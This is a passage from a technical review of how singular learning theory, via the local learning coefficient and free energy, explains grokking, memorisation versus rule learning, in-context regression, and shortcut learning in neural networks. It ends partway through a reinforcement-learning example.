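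They also derived formulas for the LLC of both solutions. With K hidden units, the LLC is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 for the memorising solution, and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalising solution. In one experiment they used p = 53 and K = 1,024, which gives an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorising and about 80,900 for generalising. By these formulas the rule is the more complex solution, which is the opposite of what they argue.

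The two formulas aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a network that effectively uses fewer units would have a lower LLC. The rule's LLC would fall below the top of the memorising range only if the network effectively used fewer than about 343 of its 1,024 units. The formulas alone therefore don't establish which solution is simpler in these networks.

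### What happens when data are taken away

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument with a different measure of complexity. They trained networks with weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector. A network can lower its loss by giving the right answer a higher score relative to the others, but this usually takes larger weights. They call a circuit, a mechanism inside the network, efficient if it produces high scores with small weights.

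A memorising circuit should get less efficient with each example it has to store, while a generalising circuit's efficiency should stay the same. The two circuits are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Weight decay favours memorising below that size and the rule above it. The strength of the weight decay shouldn't change the critical size, since weight decay penalises both circuits alike.

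Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random answers, which they could only memorise, and compared them with transformers that relied almost entirely on the rule for addition modulo 113. To reach a given score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the generalising ones did not. Results varied a lot between runs, and the most efficient memorising circuits were more efficient than the generalising ones.

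Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they had learned the rule, then continued training each one on a small subset of the same sums. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect, even though nothing in the subset contradicted the rule. This drop was sharp and happened at nearly the same subset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. They call it "ungrokking", as the reverse of grokking, and found similar results on many of their other arithmetic tasks.

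This is good evidence that a lookup table can win out over a rule just by being simpler. It is weaker evidence for a single critical dataset size. Networks that had started with the rule ended at about 70% test accuracy on subsets of 800 to 1,000 sums, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues concede that the critical size is an "oversimplified concept" because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so it is not affected by a starting point.

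On small training subsets, the networks that started with the rule also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. So some of the networks trained from scratch must have stopped short of the lowest achievable training loss.

A circuit's efficiency is also different from its LLC. If weight decay acts like a Gaussian prior, the squared length of the weights enters the free energy as a lower-order term, separate from λ log n. The experiments support the claim that memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, but they don't test whether λ is the right way to measure this. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks can also grok without weight decay, so their explanation is incomplete.

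### Thresholds without a price

A threshold in dataset size can also come from how gradients behave. Tian analysed a stage of training in which the gradient moves each hidden unit towards a feature that helps predict the answer. Units can settle stably on the features that make up the rule if there is enough data, but with too little, those features can disappear and leave only memorising ones. For addition modulo p, Tian proved that a random sample of some constant multiple of p log p sums is enough to keep the rule's features.

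The complexity argument leads to nearly the same threshold. If the rule's complexity is proportional to p and the list's is proportional to n, the two are equal when n is proportional to p. The two predictions differ only by a factor of log p, which would be hard to detect over the range of moduli that researchers normally use. Researchers therefore can't determine which explanation is right by finding a threshold of about this size.

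The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can affect which solution a network finds, even when the data and the complexity of each solution stay the same. Tian trained networks on 3,225 of the 16,129 sums modulo 127, close to the boundary between memorising and finding the rule. At learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 the networks found the rule, but at 0.005 they found solutions that didn't generalise.

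A network's capacity might also set the threshold, by forcing it to find a rule once it has no room left to memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and report that the models memorise until this capacity is full and then begin to generalise. Song and Ye got a lower figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter, for small transformers trained on random arithmetic answers. They also found that capacity alone doesn't decide the outcome, since some of their models had more than enough room to memorise the division table but learned the rule without memorising first.

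Their explanation is that these models memorise too slowly. To memorise random answers, a model needed about 12 × exp(11.1f) passes through the data, where f is the share of its capacity that the answers take up. That is about 37 passes when the answers fill a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. The smaller models often found the rule before they could finish memorising. Which solution a model reaches first therefore depends on how fast it learns each one, and the one it learns faster need not be the simpler one.

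### Sixteen tasks or a thousand

Carroll and colleagues separated the number of items from the amount of data in their study of in-context linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, t. The transformer sees a series of up to 16 inputs x, each a list of eight numbers, with answers y equal to t·x plus noise. It has to predict each answer from the examples before it.

Before training, they drew M tasks at random from a Gaussian distribution. Every training sequence used one of these tasks with new inputs and noise, so the network could train on unlimited data from only M tasks.

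The general solution is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that prefers small coefficients. If X holds the inputs so far and Y their answers, it estimates the task as

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.125, and I is the identity matrix. This formula doesn't mention the M tasks and works equally well on new ones.

The memorising solution stores the M tasks and takes a weighted average of them. Each task's weight is proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is its total squared error on the examples so far. For example, if only two tasks are stored and their predictions of the first answer are off by 0.1 and 1, the closer task already gets 98% of the weight.

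On the training tasks, the lookup is the best possible predictor for any finite M. Its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as M grows, because a long enough list of random tasks resembles the Gaussian distribution they were drawn from. The lookup's λ should rise as the list gets longer, while ridge regression's stays the same.

Carroll and colleagues derived three predictions from this. With very few tasks, the lookup should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network should learn the lookup directly. With more tasks, the lookup should be more accurate but more complex, so the network should approach ridge regression first and switch to the lookup later. With many tasks, the lookup should be only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

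They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps at each of several values of M, using the same starting weights each time and no weight decay. They tracked its loss on new tasks, which is low for ridge regression and higher for the lookup. The last column of the table gives the step at which this loss was lowest.

| Tasks in training (M) | What the network does | Lowest loss on new tasks |
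|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Goes straight to the lookup | By step 40 |
| 6–8 | Dips slightly towards ridge, then uses the lookup | Steps 1,360–1,860 |
| 16–128 | Approaches ridge, then leaves it for the lookup | Steps 2,570–14,700 |
| 182–256 | Approaches ridge, then moves part of the way to the lookup | Steps 24,900–29,700 |
| 362 or more | Approaches ridge and stays | Step 28,300 or later |

The outcomes are ordered as predicted. Networks with more tasks to memorise also moved away from ridge regression later, as predicted. Comparing the networks' outputs on the same test sequences showed the same pattern, with paths that bent further towards ridge regression as M rose. Three smaller architectures behaved similarly.

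LLC estimates for the trained networks also supported the explanation. For networks that ended up with the lookup, the LLC rose with M and exceeded that of ridge regression from about the M where networks began to visit ridge regression first. This is the closest match so far between measured complexity and the order in which a network visits two known solutions. The crossing is harder to explain as a by-product than a general rise in LLC during training, because it involves the relative LLCs of two solutions and occurs near a change in behaviour.

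### What doesn't fit

The estimated LLC of the lookup stopped rising once M exceeded 32, although a list of 128 tasks holds four times as many numbers as a list of 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may not have fully learned the lookup.

The estimator could also be responsible. Its factor nβ is set to 30, so it mainly registers changes that raise the average loss by about 1/30. Each stored task affects only one sequence in M, so with 64 tasks, damaging one enough to raise the loss on its own sequences by 1 raises the average by only 1/64. Beyond a few dozen tasks, the estimator might barely register another one. Some of the sampling runs also hadn't settled for networks with few tasks, which are the networks used to estimate the LLC of the lookup.

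LLC estimates made during training were mixed. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC jumped at about the time the network moved away from ridge regression. For larger intermediate values, the jump was faint or missing, perhaps because the LLC was falling in all the networks by then.

The timing is a bigger problem if we take the Bayesian formula literally. The loss gap between the two solutions is large even when M is in the hundreds. After m examples, ridge regression has no information about 8 − m of the eight directions in which a task can vary, and each of these directions adds about 1 to its squared error. Over the first eight predictions, the errors sum to 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36. The lookup can usually identify the right task after about three examples, even out of 362, and its total error is about 20 by a rough calculation. Averaged over 16 predictions, the gap is about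 1.

At M = 128, the network began moving away from ridge regression at step 14,700, after training on 15 million sequences. For the posterior to switch there, the ratio Δλ/Δloss would have to be about 910,000, so the lookup's λ would have to exceed ridge regression's by about 900,000. But the lookup stores only 1,024 numbers, and the largest possible λ, half the number of parameters, is about 1.3 million here. A Bayesian learner would almost certainly have switched far sooner. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions and say that the principle governing training is still unknown.

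The networks that never leave ridge regression are even harder to explain. According to the theory, the posterior should eventually favour the lookup for every finite M, because the lookup always has the lower loss. Carroll and colleagues consider whether they stopped training too early, but if the theory is taken literally, they did not. By the end of training, n/log n was about 8 million, so with a loss gap of 1 the posterior could still favour ridge regression only if Δλ were above 8 million, more than three times the number of parameters in the network.

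The remaining explanations are that the network can't represent a good enough lookup over 362 tasks, or that it can but training doesn't find it. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion, but they found slightly lower thresholds in smaller networks, which suggests that capacity plays some part. They also noticed that the threshold roughly coincides with the period when the LLC falls in all the networks. In a similar network, many weights shrank to near zero during such a fall, which could make it harder to learn anything new.

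*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied the same question with a different task. A two-layer transformer had to predict sequences, each from one of K Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which a table gives the probability of each next state from the current one. The transformer could memorise the K tables or estimate the probabilities from the sequence it was given.

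They found the same three outcomes, separated by two thresholds in K, but explain both thresholds without a complexity penalty. They attribute the lower threshold to whether the memorising or the generalising circuit forms first. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) likewise derives memorising at low task diversity and generalising at high diversity from the dynamics of gradient descent.

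Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity. As K approaches it from below, the time the network spends on the general solution grows roughly as one over the square of the remaining distance, becoming infinite at the threshold. Halving the distance makes that time about four times as long. The free energy formula gives no such limit. Above the threshold, the network seemed unable to store and retrieve any of the chains reliably.

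If the same is true of regression, a network trained on 362 tasks has no better solution to move to, so its failure to leave ridge regression doesn't count against the theory. But the obstacle to memorising can't be storage space, because the 362 tasks contain only 2,896 numbers, about one for every 900 parameters. The difficulty would have to be in finding the right stored task and using it.

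## How does grokking fit, if complexity falls when the network generalises?

Grokking seems to reverse the loss–complexity tradeoff. Under the tradeoff, a learner moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones as the number of data points grows. In grokking, the dataset stays fixed, and the network gets simpler as its test accuracy jumps, after it has already fit the training data almost perfectly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the tradeoff they used to explain ridge regression doesn't account for transitions that lower complexity, but say the Bayesian framework could still describe them through the lower-order terms of the free energy.

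The free energy can help explain why a network eventually learns the rule. It can't explain why the network memorises first, or for how long, because it has no term for training time. Most explanations of the delay therefore come from theories of training, in which the network reaches the memorising solution first because it is easy to reach, and then leaves it slowly.

### A tie in training loss

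Whether there is a tradeoff depends on which loss we compare. Over the whole addition table, a network that has memorised the training sums has a high loss and one that has learned the rule has almost none, so if the second is also simpler, there is no tradeoff. On the training sums alone, both have a loss near zero, so the main difference between them is the λ log n term, which favours the simpler solution. Cullen and colleagues base their account of grokking on this near-equality in training loss.

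Even a small difference in λ would be decisive. In the baseline experiment, the networks train on 40% of the sums modulo 53, or 1,123 of 2,809, so log n is about 7. If the rule's λ were lower than that of memorisation by only 10, its free energy would be lower by about 70. The rule would then have about 10³⁰ times as much posterior weight, so a Bayesian learner with this dataset would practically never memorise.

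Lower-order terms could reverse this preference if they favoured memorising by more than 70. But memorising would then stay dominant at this dataset size no matter how long the network trained.

These calculations also use the formula far outside its intended range, because the λ of such a network can exceed the number of training sums. By the formula L + λ/n, a phase with a λ of 5,000 would have an expected extra loss of about 4.5 on each new sum, which is more than the total loss of 4.0 from guessing at random among the 53 answers.

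With weight decay, the memorised list and the rule are not exactly tied. Training then minimises the loss plus a penalty on large weights, and Varma and colleagues found that the rule needs smaller weights than a long memorised list. Moving from the list to the rule therefore lowers the quantity that training minimises, as in ordinary descent, but the delay still needs explaining.

### A rise and then a fall

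Cullen and colleagues made the clearest measurements of the LLC during grokking, using two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units from 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC using only the training sums. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The average LLC rose to a peak, then declined as accuracy on the held-out sums climbed. The pattern was similar for other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

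A standard measure of curvature, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, rose and fell with the LLC until the network had generalised. After that, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the curvature rose again. This can happen if fewer directions affect the loss but the remaining ones get steeper. For example, if the loss near a solution changed from w₁² + w₂² to 10w₁², the curvature measure would rise from 4 to 20 while λ fell from 1 to 1/2. The different trends after generalisation are good evidence that the LLC estimates don't just measure curvature.

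A measure that doesn't rely on the LLC shows the same rise and fall. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how small a file they could compress a network into. Compressing the raw weights shows almost no change, because most of the file is noise from random initialisation and training. They therefore first rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with lower-rank ones, keeping the change in loss below a set limit. They trained small transformers on four arithmetic operations modulo 113. In networks trained with their regulariser, the compressed size rose as the network memorised and fell as it generalised. In networks trained without regularisation, the compressed size stayed large and the networks never generalised.

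The fall is partly built into this experiment, because DeMoss and colleagues' regulariser combines weight decay and noise with a penalty on the effective rank of the weight matrices, and low rank helps make a network compressible. The result also depends on how complexity is measured. When they simplified networks by rounding alone, they could no longer detect the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay.

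Neither study establishes that the network generalises because its complexity falls. A network might instead build the rule while it still holds the memorised list, and then lose the list. Its complexity would peak while it held both and fall as the list disappeared, after it had already learned the rule. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to measure the complexity of the list and the rule separately within the same network.

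### Is memorising really the more complex solution?

If grokking is a move to a simpler solution, the rule should have a lower LLC than the memorised list. The formulas of Cullen and colleagues, explained in the previous section, appear to give the opposite order. With p = 53 and 1,024 units, they give an LLC of about 80,900 for the rule and 2,800 to 27,100 for memorising. The rule would have to use at most 35 units for its LLC to fall below that range.

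The bottom of the range can be ruled out for these networks. If each hidden unit's two lists of weights, u and v, are frozen at random values, as the memorising formula assumes, its response to the pair (a, b) is (u_a + v_b)². Linear combinations of such responses can produce any pattern on the 53 × 53 table, so the responses of 1,024 random units are almost certain to be linearly independent. Each of the 53 outputs then has 1,024 effective weights, which gives an LLC of 53 × 1,024/2, or about 27,100.

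The figure of 80,900 is too high. At an ordinary solution, λ is half the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the outputs. The whole table has 2,809 sums with 53 outputs each, which limits λ to about 74,400. On the 1,123 training sums, the limit is just under 30,000. The formula exceeds these limits because it counts every change in the network's quadratic functions, including changes that don't alter the outputs for inputs of the form (a, b).

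Only the memorising formula leaves out the hidden weights, so a fairer comparison would count only the output weights for both solutions. Andrey Gromov found an exact solution for this kind of network in which the weights of each hidden unit follow a wave of a single frequency. Squaring the sum of two such waves gives a constant, waves of twice the frequency in a and in b, and products of a wave in a with a wave in b. Across all 26 possible frequencies, there are at most 209 independent responses, however many hidden units the network has. The LLC is then at most 53 × 209/2, or about 5,500, which is about a fifth of the value for memorising.

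So the order that Cullen and colleagues propose is plausible, although they never compare the two values numerically. Their exception for networks that effectively use fewer units is less simple than it sounds, because a unit whose weights are all zero can still raise λ by up to about 26, a third of what an active unit adds. This is because its weights can grow and start to affect the output.

The final LLC they measured also grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, which doesn't fit well with a small, fixed set of responses. The extra complexity might come from the hidden weights, which the fairer comparison leaves out, or from a rule that the network spreads over a constant fraction of its units.

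The estimates can show that complexity fell during a run, but not whether the theoretical values are right. When Cullen and colleagues changed how strongly the sampler was held near the solution, the estimate for the same network varied by orders of magnitude. Their sampling setting, nβ = 30, also rules out estimates like 27,000. An estimate that high would require the loss to rise by 900 on average, whereas a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of about 0.5 per sum.

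### Transitions in the amount of data

Another way to apply Bayesian theory is to treat grokking as a transition in sample size rather than training time, as Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) do in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They trained networks with added noise until the weights settled into a steady distribution, which in their setup is a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior.

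In one of their models, the correct answer depends on a single hidden direction in a 150-dimensional input, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. At first, the network's 700 hidden units fluctuate at random with respect to this direction. Aligning a unit with it makes the unit's weights less probable under the prior, raising their negative log prior probability by about 150. Alignment is therefore favoured only if it reduces the error enough to outweigh this drop in prior probability. When the data become informative enough, some units abruptly align and the rest don't. With still more data, all the units align.

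Rubin and colleagues tested this by lowering the assumed noise in the answers, which has a similar effect to adding data. Networks in ensembles of 200 began to learn the cubic part at about the predicted noise level, and the change was sharper in larger networks. They also calculated a similar transition for modular addition in a network with 1,000 squaring units.

The penalty for alignment here comes from the prior, not from λ log n, so this is an example of lower-order terms determining when a transition happens. But it is an ordinary transition, in which extra structure becomes worthwhile because it lowers the error. The network doesn't replace a memorised list with a simpler rule. The modular addition calculation includes every sum in the training data, leaving no unseen sums on which the network could fail. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation removes the gap between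 training and test performance, though they also simulated finite datasets in which the gap appears.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking is a true transition, which gets sharper as the system grows, or a steep but smooth change, which stays rounded. They trained small transformers on addition modulo each of 13 primes and varied the share of sums used for training, with 50 seeds for each combination. For each trained network, they measured how much of the variation in its internal representations lay in the five strongest directions.

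As p grew, the change got steeper and stayed centred on roughly the same share of the sums, about 39%. In a finer sweep with primes up to 397, the centre was at about 42%. Near this share, the variation between seeds kept growing with p, whereas it would level off if the change were smooth. This is fairly strong evidence against the one smooth alternative that Bi and colleagues tried. They couldn't determine whether the transition is first-order, like boiling. One statistic suggested that it was for the two largest primes, but a first-order transition should also split the runs near the threshold into two distinct groups, and they didn't split.

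The transformers of DeMoss and colleagues learned addition modulo 113 from 20% of the sums, so the 40% figure is not a general minimum for learning the rule. A constant share also means the number of sums needed grows like p², faster than the p or p log p that the previous section's arguments give. One possible reason is that Bi and colleagues stopped every run by 40,000 steps, and networks trained on less data might have needed longer. They also measured only the final state of each network, so their results don't explain the delay during a single run.

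### Waiting to cross a ridge

A delay can arise if a ridge of higher loss separates the memorising solution from the rule. The network stays at the memorising solution until random fluctuations in training carry it over the ridge. Chemical reactions behave similarly, and under the Arrhenius law their average waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier divided by the temperature. In SGD, the fluctuations come from computing gradients on small batches, so the effective temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

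Weight decay can create such a ridge even in a linear network with at least three layers. In a three-layer network, a mode's strength u is the product of three weights, so their squares add up to at least 3u^(2/3). For small u, this is far larger than u, so the penalty for starting to learn the mode exceeds the reduction in loss. If the mode's true strength is 1 and the penalty is a tenth of the sum of squared weights, the penalised loss is 0.500 at u = 0, rises to 0.504 at u = 0.008, then falls to 0.278 at u = 0.78.

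Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately trapped three-layer linear networks behind such ridges. A network with random starting weights learned both modes in the data within about 10 passes through it. A network that started with only one mode stayed in that state for about 5,500 passes, then abruptly learned the other. One that started with neither took more than 10,000 passes. When they varied the learning rate over a tenfold range, the logarithm of the waiting time was nearly linear in the batch size divided by the learning rate, as the Arrhenius law predicts.

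Ersoy and Wiesner also reproduced the gap between training and test error. With only 25 training examples, a network that began in the one-mode trap had a higher error on test data than on training data for about 1,500 passes. The test error then fell sharply, almost to the level of the training error. A linear network can't memorise these data, so they conclude that grokking may not require memorisation.

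This has three weaknesses as an account of grokking on arithmetic. First, the network that started from random weights never got trapped, whereas networks that grok do so from ordinary random starts. Second, the barrier height that fits the waiting times, 0.15, is about fifty times the height they calculated along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the network's many other directions, but the waiting times still could not have been predicted from the calculated height. Third, and most seriously, these networks escape from one mode to two, which raises the rank and therefore the LLC, so the experiment reproduces the delay but not the fall in complexity.

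Grokking also doesn't always require batch noise. When every step uses the whole training set, there is no batch noise, so the effective temperature is zero. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained their modular addition transformer this way, and it still grokked.

Other work disagrees about whether noise or geometry matters more. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) argues that noise alone is not enough, and that adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each parameter, have to channel it in useful directions. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that training moves mostly within a few directions, while the loss becomes more steeply curved in the others during the memorising plateau. It describes generalisation as an escape from this confinement. Ersoy and Wiesner also cite Zhang, Shang, Yang and Zhang, who found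 no barrier of the kind Rubin and colleagues had proposed and compared grokking to glass, which keeps settling slowly without having to cross a single barrier.

Singular learning theory would add something here if the free energy could predict the waiting time. Lakkapragada tested this in December 2025, in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, and found only a loose relationship between the waiting time and the change in free energy.

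This was not a test of the Arrhenius law, which depends on the height of the barrier between two valleys. That barrier can be low even when the valleys differ greatly in depth, and Lakkapragada leaves a method for estimating it to future work. The sign of the relationship matched the prediction but is hard to interpret. Lakkapragada defines the change as free energy before grokking minus free energy after, which should be positive if free energy falls, but then states that the change is negative, so it is unclear whether larger drops in free energy came with longer or shorter waits. The comparison also leaves out the 332 of 500 runs that hadn't grokked by the end of training, which may include the slowest ones.

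Cullen and colleagues found that at higher learning rates, the gap between training and validation accuracy closed sooner and the LLC peaked at a lower value. They suggest that larger steps steer training away from complex solutions, and stress that this is an interpretation. But larger steps also cover the same distance in fewer passes and add more noise, and either effect could close the gap sooner.

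### Slow learning without a ridge

A network can also take a long time to generalise because there is little pressure on it to change. Cullen and colleagues draw on a group of theories, including one by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, in which grokking is a move from "lazy" to "rich" learning. In the lazy stage, the hidden weights hardly move, and the output layer fits the training data using the hidden units' random responses. In the rich stage, the hidden units change and become useful for the task. Tian's theory divides the training of squaring networks in a similar way.

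The delay follows from how gradients reach the hidden layer. The gradient there is the remaining training error multiplied by the output weights. Once the output layer fits the training sums, the error is nearly zero, so the hidden units receive almost no signal. Weight decay keeps the error from disappearing completely. If F holds the hidden responses, Y the correct answers, both centred on zero, and η is the strength of the weight decay, the error left by the best output weights is

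η (FFᵀ + ηI)⁻¹ Y

In the simplest case, where FFᵀ is the identity matrix, this is the correct answers multiplied by η/(1 + η). With η = 0.01, about 1% of the original signal remains, and it points towards the correct answers. With a tenth of the weight decay, only about 0.1% remains. Each hidden unit then changes to increase the overlap between its responses and the correct answers. Networks can also grok without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only source of a useful signal.

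On this account, the network memorises first because fitting the output weights is fast, and it learns the rule later because the hidden units have to learn it slowly from a weak signal. The account doesn't require a ridge or batch noise, so it is compatible with grokking when every step uses the whole training set.

The two explanations of the delay predict different amounts of variation between repeated runs. If a network has to wait for a chance fluctuation to carry it over a single ridge, and the chance is the same at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting times should be about equal to their mean. If the hidden units learn steadily from a weak signal, runs with similar starting weights should take similar times. Training repeatedly from the same saved memorising network, with the batches shuffled differently each time, would test this.

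The LLC would fall under either explanation. In the lazy stage, 1,024 random hidden units give 1,024 independent responses. If training reorganises the units into waves, at most 209 independent responses remain, so the complexity of the output layer falls too. That would happen even if the network only followed the gradient towards useful features, with no bias towards simple solutions.

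## Why do shortcuts come first, and when does training leave them?

In grokking, the memorised list and the rule fit the training data almost equally well and differ clearly only on unseen data. A shortcut can likewise fit the training data almost as well as the intended rule. In the Waterbirds image dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a network can label most images correctly from the background alone. In singular learning theory, a shortcut is a phase with a low λ and a loss only slightly above that of the intended rule.

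That small excess loss comes from exposing cases, the training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a waterbird on land. Suppose they make up a share s of the data and the intended rule makes no errors. The shortcut does best if it gives its own answer a probability of 1 − s, and its average loss is then

Δloss = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

If the intended rule's λ is higher by 100, the rule for critical sample sizes gives these values:

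| Share of exposing cases | Excess loss of the shortcut | Critical sample size | Exposing cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 2,400 | 240 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 17,400 | 174 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 151,000 | 151 |

When cases that expose the shortcut become 100 times rarer, the posterior needs about 63 times as much data to leave it. The increase is less than a hundredfold because the shortcut predicts more confidently when these cases are rare, so each one adds more to its loss.

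If no training cases expose the shortcut, the two solutions have the same loss, and more data of the same kind favors the shortcut more strongly. Its posterior odds grow like n¹⁰⁰, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples multiplies them by 10¹⁰⁰.

A network can also keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. If each memorised exception adds 1 to λ, as in the earlier example, the shortcut plus a list of exceptions is simpler than the intended rule until the list reaches 100 items. If the shortcut fails on one example in a thousand, the list reaches that length after 100,000 examples.

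Trained networks do seem to make such lists. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, disturbed the inputs of fully trained networks and found that the networks' answers changed far more often on exposing cases than on others. Kumar used this to find likely exposing cases in Waterbirds and give them more weight in training. Accuracy on the group of images the network classified worst rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the memorising to a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on exposing cases in the training data but hardly affect accuracy on other cases. Accuracy on new exposing cases stayed poor, so a low training loss is weak evidence that a network has dropped a shortcut.

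### Predicting the switch in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether a tradeoff of this kind predicts the dataset size at which networks leave a shortcut. They started from minimum description length. Imagine sending the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. You first describe a model, then use it to encode the labels, and a label to which the model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits. Leaving out the randomness that no model can remove, the total is

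model bits + N × excess data bits per image

The model bits correspond to λ log n, except that they don't grow with N. A complex model beats a simple one once N exceeds the difference in model bits divided by the difference in excess bits per image.

The task was a modified version of Colored MNIST, in which a network must tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. Each digit is red or green. In most images, one colour marks digits of at least 5 and the other marks smaller digits, but in a minority the colours are swapped. Some versions also have a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge, which shows whether the colours are swapped.

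In the first experiment, there was no watermark, and a quarter of the images had swapped colours. Colour alone therefore gives the right label 75% of the time, with an average loss of 0.81 bits per image, while the digit's shape always gives the right label. For every 1,000 images, the colour model's total loss grows by 811 bits more than the shape model's. The network should switch to shape when this difference exceeds the extra bits needed to describe the shape model.

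Those model bits were hard to estimate. For each feature, Marty and colleagues made datasets with everything else shuffled, so that only that feature predicted the label. They trained new networks on larger and larger samples and measured each network's loss on the next block of images. The model bits are the total excess over the final loss. If the loss is 1 bit too high for the first 500 images and 0.2 bits too high for the next 1,000, the model takes 700 bits. This method, called prequential coding, computes the running total from the free energy formula, with trained networks in place of a Bayesian learner. Marty and colleagues also included half-learned versions of each model, such as one that recognises only rough shapes.

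They then trained networks on the original images at many dataset sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switch points were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976. As predicted, networks stopped relying on colour sooner when colour was a less reliable guide to the label.

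Marty and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a loss–complexity tradeoff governs what trained networks learn. They measured each feature's complexity separately, as the number of examples a network needs to learn it by gradient descent, then correctly predicted what happened when the features competed. But that number depends on anything that makes a feature slow to learn, such as a weak gradient, so the correct predictions don't establish that λ is the cause.

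The networks also switched gradually, using some of both features near the transition, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one entirely. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because each estimate requires training many networks from scratch.

### When more data leads to a worse cue

In a second experiment, more data eventually made networks less robust. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random and swapped the colours in half of the images, so that colour alone did not predict the label. Shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, with a loss of 0.61 bits per image. But the watermark showed whether the colours were swapped, so colour and watermark together predicted every label, including the flipped ones. To use this cue, a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns, which would not help with images that had new watermarks.

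The networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they relied on the watermark instead. Adding more patterns to memorise delayed this switch, as the theory predicts.

The learner therefore uses the intended feature within a window of dataset sizes, where there is enough data for the simple shortcut's errors to outweigh its simplicity, but too little to justify the complex cue. Suppose the colour, shape and watermark models take 100, 2,000 and 20,000 bits to describe, and have excess losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 bits per image. Shape then gives the shortest total description between about 6,300 and 30,000 images. If noisier labels raised shape's excess loss to 0.85 bits, the window would disappear. The learner would go straight from colour to the watermark at about 22,000 images, skipping shape like the phases above the lower convex hull.

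Marty and colleagues tested the two edges of the window in separate experiments, so they haven't shown a network entering and leaving it on a single task. The second edge is still a useful warning, because people usually try to fix shortcuts by collecting more data. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can sometimes protect a network from unreliable cues. They also suggest that pretraining could make the intended feature easier to learn, so that the network enters the window earlier, but they didn't test this.

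### An agent that heads for the corner

In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) chooses actions and receives rewards, so there is no log loss to trade against complexity. Elliott and colleagues instead use regret, the gap between the highest achievable average reward and the agent's own. They estimate it from n episodes and put it in the posterior in place of the loss. The agent's actions affect which episodes it sees, so episodes collected at one parameter setting are a biased sample for another. To correct for this, Elliott and colleagues weight each episode by its probability under the new setting divided by its probability under the setting that produced it. They prove that the free energy formula still holds with these changes, and so does the rule for critical sample sizes that follows from it.

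The proof for optimal policies requires that no episode can earn more than the best average reward from its starting point, which holds if actions have predictable results. The proof for suboptimal policies, which an agent passes through during training, also requires a condition on the variance that researchers would have to check in each case. Doubling every reward halves the critical value of n/log n, so the predicted sample size also depends on the units of reward.

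They tested the theory on an agent, drawn as a mouse, that looks for cheese on an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. It earns 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount factor for each extra step it takes. In the main runs, the discount factor was 0.98, and the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Most agents passed through three stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Average LLC estimate |
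|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

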